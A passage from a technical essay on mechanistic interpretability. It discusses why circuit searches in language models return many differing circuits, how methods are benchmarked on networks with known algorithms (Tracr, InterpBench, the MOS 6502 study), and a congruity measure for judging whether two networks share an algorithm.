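Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the same motions using different quantities. A researcher who only wants to predict a network's answers can use any of the 85 circuits. The choice matters more to someone who wants to remove a behaviour, because deleting one circuit that can produce it may leave another intact.

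Researchers could also tighten the criteria. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation because it involves one more neuron. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests combining several kinds of test and requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. This should shorten the list, as the example of P and Q suggests, but it may also eliminate every candidate. If two separate circuits can each produce a behaviour, neither is necessary, so requiring a circuit to be both sufficient and necessary would rule out both.

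### Circuits that differ when the inputs change

The circuit a search returns also depends on the examples used. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with others that mean the same thing can produce a substantially different circuit. If these circuits are versions of one mechanism, each should also work on the inputs used to find the others.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. Induction heads can do this with any words. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them.

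Researchers searched for circuits in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using an algorithm called ACDC. It goes through a model's connections one at a time, replaces the activation each one carries with its value on a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. Three searches for each condition in each model gave 75 circuits. Each beat 100 random circuits of the same size.

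The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, while circuits from two searches in the same band had an average overlap of only 0.385. In all five models, the extra difference between bands was real but small, from 0.013 to 0.032. A researcher with one circuit per band might therefore mistake variation between searches for evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

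The circuits were much more alike in behaviour than in structure. On average, they were only two or three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions worked nearly as well as complete circuits. The main exception was that circuits from common words did worse on rare words than circuits from rare words did on common words, by 20 points in the largest model (71.7% against 92.1%). Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the connections in the others.

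Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They added the connections specific to one band to those found in all five conditions, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on that band and 0.733 on the others, compared with 0.010 for random connections. These gains close nearly all of the 0.76 gap between the shared connections and a full circuit, but the paper also reports that connections found in only one band close almost none of it. The added connections therefore probably included some that several bands share, which would make the similar gains less surprising.

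The researchers also swapped activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether both prompts came from the same band. But they made the swaps at the last position and at the layer where swapping worked best, which in some models was the last or second-to-last layer. By then the activation may already contain the answer. The swaps are good evidence that the model represents its answer in the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

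### Would the tests have detected two mechanisms?

A finding of no difference is informative only if the tests could have detected a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the network had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. Six networks learned both rules and used different parts for each. Ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall, and ablating the feed-forward layers there impaired recall but not copying.

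In these six networks, circuits found for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can detect separate mechanisms at least when they use different kinds of component. Two mechanisms that share the same heads would be harder to separate, especially because ACDC keeps or drops each connection at all token positions at once.

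The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. Band-specific connections again helped other bands almost as much as their own (94% to 99%). Rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task. Both tasks have a simple rule that doesn't depend on how common the words are, so a single mechanism was likely from the start. The experiments are good evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism, but they don't show how often this happens on tasks that a model could solve in several ways.

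The results also depend on a strict definition of removing the rest of the network. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those the search rejected. Under this looser rule, the measured accuracy of the connections found in all five conditions was 22 to 85 percentage points higher. If a circuit passes only the looser test, much of its performance may come from connections outside it.

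### Changing the method as well

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that different circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small do not all describe the same mechanism. Mahale varied the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and other choices, taking every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%, and their behaviour agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short standard description. The most common description, which applied to 41% of circuits, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, attributed it to late layers.

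Differences in size account for part of the low overlap. About a third of the circuits had ten connections, while the median had 200. A circuit of ten connections that lies entirely inside one of 200 has an overlap of 5%. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the circuits' descriptions disagreed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits.

Many of these circuits may also be fragments of a larger mechanism. Just over half of them passed on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour suffers when the circuit is removed. Removing a few connections can break a behaviour even if those connections can't produce it on their own. An early circuit and a late one could both be parts of the three-step mechanism that Wang and colleagues described, in which case we would have no reason to expect them to behave alike in isolation.

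Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed, and in the four larger models every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the copying task. The two studies therefore don't directly contradict each other. A fairer comparison would use only the Mahale circuits that can do the task alone, and test whether connections found in just one of them also improve the others.

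## Comparing with networks whose algorithm is known

Nobody knows for certain which parts of GPT-2 small identify the indirect object, so when two search methods return different circuits, researchers can't check either against the right answer. Even the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand is an uncertain standard. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) swapped activations one component at a time and found that swapping some components outside that circuit changed the model's answer more often than swapping some inside it. Swapping the first feed-forward layer, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

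Researchers can test a method on a system that people designed, because the correct description of that system is known. If the method gives a wrong or uninformative description, researchers have little reason to trust it on a network that nobody understands.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The best-known test of this kind came from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, while it started up three video games. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard ways of analysing brain data would produce that description.

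They first removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain region. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed. These transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, which only one of the games happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to call them "Donkey Kong transistors". Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they ablate a component and name it after the behaviour that fails.

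Jonas and Kording examined transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn but which had no direct role in setting it. A probe can mislead in the same way, by detecting a variable in units that have no direct role in computing it.

Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another, gave mixed results. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of calculations. But for one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for another it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip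 adds two numbers.

A chip differs from a brain or a neural network in many ways, and the narrow choice of inputs may explain part of the failure. Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. But most of these results looked like ordinary findings about brains, and only someone who already knew how the chip worked could have identified the misleading ones.

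### Turning a program into a transformer

A chip has no attention heads, so researchers can't use it to test methods designed for transformers. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that converts a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation applies the same function at every position, as a feed-forward layer does. A select operation determines which positions each position attends to, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. For example, if the values are 10, 20 and 30 and a position attends to the first two, it receives their average, 15.

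A short RASP program can sort a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller. In the list 7, 3, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. Each count is its number's place in the sorted list, starting from 0, so the program moves each number to its place and gets 3, 5, 7.

To compile a program, Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists every value each operation could produce. Each list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited. Tracr then turns each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each pair of select and aggregate operations into an attention head. It arranges these blocks and heads in layers so that each comes after those it depends on, and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. Finally, it writes the weights. In the compiled sorting network, the first attention and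 feed-forward layers do the counting, the second attention layer moves the numbers, and the last feed-forward layer does nothing.

Researchers know a compiled network's algorithm, its intermediate values and their causal roles. But compiled networks may be too easy to analyse, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two variables share a direction. A search method could find the circuit by discarding whatever is zero, which would not work on a trained network. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream so that variables had to share directions, but Gupta and colleagues point out that components that were completely zero stayed zero.

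### Training more natural weights to keep the algorithm

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to carry out the compiled algorithms. They started from interchange intervention training, which reverses an alignment search. Researchers choose the matching components in advance, then adjust the network's weights until swaps have the predicted effects.

This leaves a loophole, because training never touches the components that match no variable. Suppose the network should compute 3x + 2 in a component A. It could learn this instead:

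A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x, output = A + B + C

For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is right. Copying A from a run with x = 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. But copying B from that run gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B is supposed to play no part in the calculation.

The strict version of the training closes the loophole by also swapping activations in the unmatched components and penalising any change in the output. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when nothing is swapped. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until swaps in either matched or unmatched components always gave the intended output on held-out inputs. The full collection has 86 networks, including one that carries out a simplified version of the three-step algorithm for indirect object identification.

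The resulting weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the compiled weights were. The new networks' accuracy also changed more like an ordinary network's when the researchers ablated the components that a circuit search had rejected. Replacing the activations of components outside the intended circuit with activations from another input, or with an average, had almost no effect.

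Setting activations to zero gave a different result. In one network, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that zeroing is widely considered unreliable. The training allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant that the rest of the network relies on, and zeroing removes that constant. So the "known" circuit contains the components that make the answer vary with the input, but the network may also need others.

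### How well circuit searches do

When the circuit is known, researchers can score a search by how well it ranks the circuit's connections above the others. The usual measure, edge AUROC, is the probability that a random connection from the circuit gets a higher score than a random one from outside it. For example, a search might give the circuit's two connections scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three others 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The circuit's connection has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

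*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) explains the advantage of AUROC over a circuit's faithfulness as a measure. An AUROC of 1 always means a perfect ranking, but nobody knows the best or worst faithfulness score a search could achieve in a realistic network.

However, a method with a high AUROC can still select many wrong connections, because most connections lie outside the circuit. If ten of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, and one of those ten scores higher than 95% of the other 990, about 50 wrong connections rank above it.

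Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on their 16 main networks. ACDC, which tests one connection at a time, did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits people had found by hand, had not established which of the two was better. ACDC also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A refined version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

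These rankings may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks. They noticed that the networks had very small gradients, which put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The gradients may have been small because training had continued until both kinds of swap gave perfect results. Mueller and colleagues compared methods mostly on ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and also trained one network with a known circuit for indirect object identification. The best methods on their benchmark either estimated effects from gradients or learned what to keep. ACDC had earlier beaten basic versions of both kinds. In a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both helped, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

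Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) report the most recent scores in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* They trained one neural network on examples of networks with known circuits, then used it to predict the circuits of 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, with the middle half of the cases between 0.841 and 0.980. A version that scored connections without passing information between them reached 0.926. Another new method, which learns separately for each network which connections preserve the output, reached 0.950. Reruns of the older methods were competitive with both new methods. With only 16 cases and such a wide spread, these differences are too small to rank the methods, and Tan and colleagues don't claim theirs is the best.

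They also trained and tested their predictor only on networks made by the strict training procedure, so it may have learned to recognise traces of that procedure, such as components that stay constant on every input, rather than features common to circuits in general. The benchmark may also favour algorithms that are easy to train into a network. When Tan and colleagues applied the procedure to 30 further compiled programs, only eight of the resulting networks passed their check.

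Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny network with a single task won't be reliable on a large language model. But a method that scores 0.95 on the small networks may still fail on a language model, which performs many tasks with the same components.

### Why similar activations are weak evidence of a shared algorithm

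Networks with known algorithms can also help calibrate comparisons between networks whose algorithms are unknown. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) study how to tell whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. If a small model and a large one share an algorithm, researchers could study the small one and apply the explanation to both.

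An obvious approach is to run both networks on the same inputs and measure how similar their activations are. One common measure is centred kernel alignment. In its linear form, it is

‖X'Y‖² / (‖X'X‖ · ‖Y'Y‖)

X and Y contain the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the activations match up to a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

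The similarity measure can be low for two networks that store the same variable. Suppose one network's only activation is t, while the other stores t and an unrelated number u with ten times the spread of t. The measure is then about 0.01, because most of the variation in the second network's activations comes from u.

The similarity score between two networks' activations can also be 1 when their mechanisms differ. Suppose two networks both store a, b and a + b. The first outputs the stored sum, while the second adds a and b again without using the stored sum. Their activations are identical on every input, but changing the stored sum changes only the first network's answer. Matching activations are therefore evidence that two networks compute the same values, but not that they use those values in the same way.

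Sun and Toneva prove bounds that make a related point. An algorithm has many implementations, meaning networks that carry it out with different weights. Let D be the distance between the sets of implementations of two algorithms, and d the distance between the activations of two networks that carry them out. Under several assumptions,

(d − e₁)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ K₁ + K₂ + d + e₂

K₁ and K₂ are the greatest distances between two implementations of the same algorithm. L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the activations, and e₁ and e₂ allow for imperfections such as differences between the networks' outputs.

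Suppose e₁ and e₂ are 0, L is 1, and K₁ and K₂ are both 3. If d is 8, D is at least 4, so the algorithms must differ. If d is 0, D can be anything from 0 to 6. Researchers can therefore rule out a shared algorithm when the activations are very different, but they can't confirm one from identical activations when an algorithm's implementations vary widely.

### Measuring congruity

The procedure that Sun and Toneva propose measures the difference between two networks against the variation among implementations of each. It has four steps:

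1. Find components that don't matter to the behaviour in each network, and alter them to make two variants of that network. The variants should still use the original algorithm, because the components that carry it out haven't changed.
2. Run all the variants on the same inputs and record their activations.
3. Take a variant of the first network and check whether its activations are closer to those of its sibling or to those of a variant of the second network. Score 1 if the sibling is at least as close, and 0 otherwise. Do the same starting from the second network.
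4. Repeat this n times and add up the scores to get a total s.

The distance in the third step is the error that remains when a linear function predicts one network's activations from the other's, and vice versa. The final score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two networks share an algorithm, a sibling should be closer about half the time. 100 rounds give 200 comparisons, so s is about 100, and s/n and congruity are both about 1. If the sibling is closer in 190 of the 200 comparisons, s/n is 1.9 and congruity is 0.1.

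The variants add causal information that comparing activations alone doesn't provide. In the stored-sum example, the second network doesn't use the sum, so its variants can alter it. The first network's variants must preserve the sum but can alter the stored a and b. The two sets of variants therefore differ, even though the original networks had identical activations.

Because the formula adds the two directions together, it can give perfect congruity to two sets of variants that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants are almost identical, while the second network's variants are at a distance of 10 from them and 14 from one another. When the comparison starts from the first network, the sibling is always closer and the score is 1. When it starts from the second, the sibling is always farther away and the score is 0. Then s/n is 1, and so is congruity. Reporting the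 two directions separately would reveal the difference.

### Sorting and counting

To calibrate the measure, Sun and Toneva used a task with known algorithms: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list first and then check it in different ways, and two look for repeated numbers without sorting. Three of the six work as follows on lists of three numbers:

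| Algorithm | List 3, 1, 2 | List 1, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sort from high to low, add 0, 1, 2 in turn, and check that all the results are equal | 3, 3, 3: yes | 2, 3, 3: no |
| Sort, and check that odd and even numbers alternate | 1, 2, 3: yes | 1, 2, 2: no |
| Replace each number with how many others are smaller, and check for repeats | 2, 0, 1: yes | 0, 1, 1: no |

They compiled each algorithm into a transformer and used Gupta and colleagues' strict training to make 100 variants of it. The variants had two to six layers, two to eight attention heads, and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

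Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged an intermediate 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, which share a major step, and 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. The measure therefore distinguished networks that behave almost identically but use different algorithms.

The low scores between networks with different algorithms are better evidence than the high scores between networks with the same algorithm, because a measure that ignored the algorithm would not have produced the low scores. If the variants of two networks with the same algorithm come from the same pool of 100, a sibling is no more likely to be closer than any other member, so congruity should be close to 1 with any distance measure.

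### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva then applied the procedure to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models, the largest with nearly 3 billion parameters. Nobody designed these models' algorithms, so the expected answers came from earlier circuit studies. Merullo and colleagues (2024) had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit. Tigges and colleagues (2024) had found that Pythia models of different sizes share a circuit that differs from GPT-2's.

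The researchers made ten variants of each model by altering attention heads outside the known circuit. They replaced these heads' outputs with the outputs from a sentence with the two names swapped, then compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families.

This agrees with the circuit studies, but it doesn't show that congruity detected the algorithms. Models in the same family also share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar whatever algorithm they use for this task. Separating the two explanations would require models from different families that use the same algorithm, or models from one family that use different algorithms. The permutation networks avoid much of this problem because networks with the same algorithm varied widely in size.

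Two pairs also broke the pattern. Pythia-160M had raised congruity with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva can't explain this, though they suggest that the heads that copy the name to the output may be similar in these models. They argue from congruity that interpreting Pythia-160M is enough to understand Pythia-2.8B on this task, but a researcher who relied on congruity alone might also have extended the explanation to GPT-2 medium, which works differently according to the circuit studies.

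Scores also seem hard to compare between experiments. In a third test, the researchers compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech from examples. Congruity across all tokens was 0.48, higher than the average among the sorting algorithms, and the researchers used this score as their baseline. Congruity was significantly higher for sentence-ending punctuation and for closing brackets and quotation marks. They had expected this because predicting such tokens depends mainly on syntax. Without the baseline, a reader might have taken any score near 0.48 as a sign of a shared algorithm.

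Finally, researchers need to know which components they can safely alter. Sun and Toneva reply that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because patching can quickly identify individual components that don't matter. But components that seem unimportant one at a time may matter together, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do when the regular heads fail. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that no single combination of search method and measure recovers the full known circuit for indirect object identification, and that different combinations miss different heads. If a search misses a head that the algorithm needs, the altered networks may no longer carry out that algorithm.
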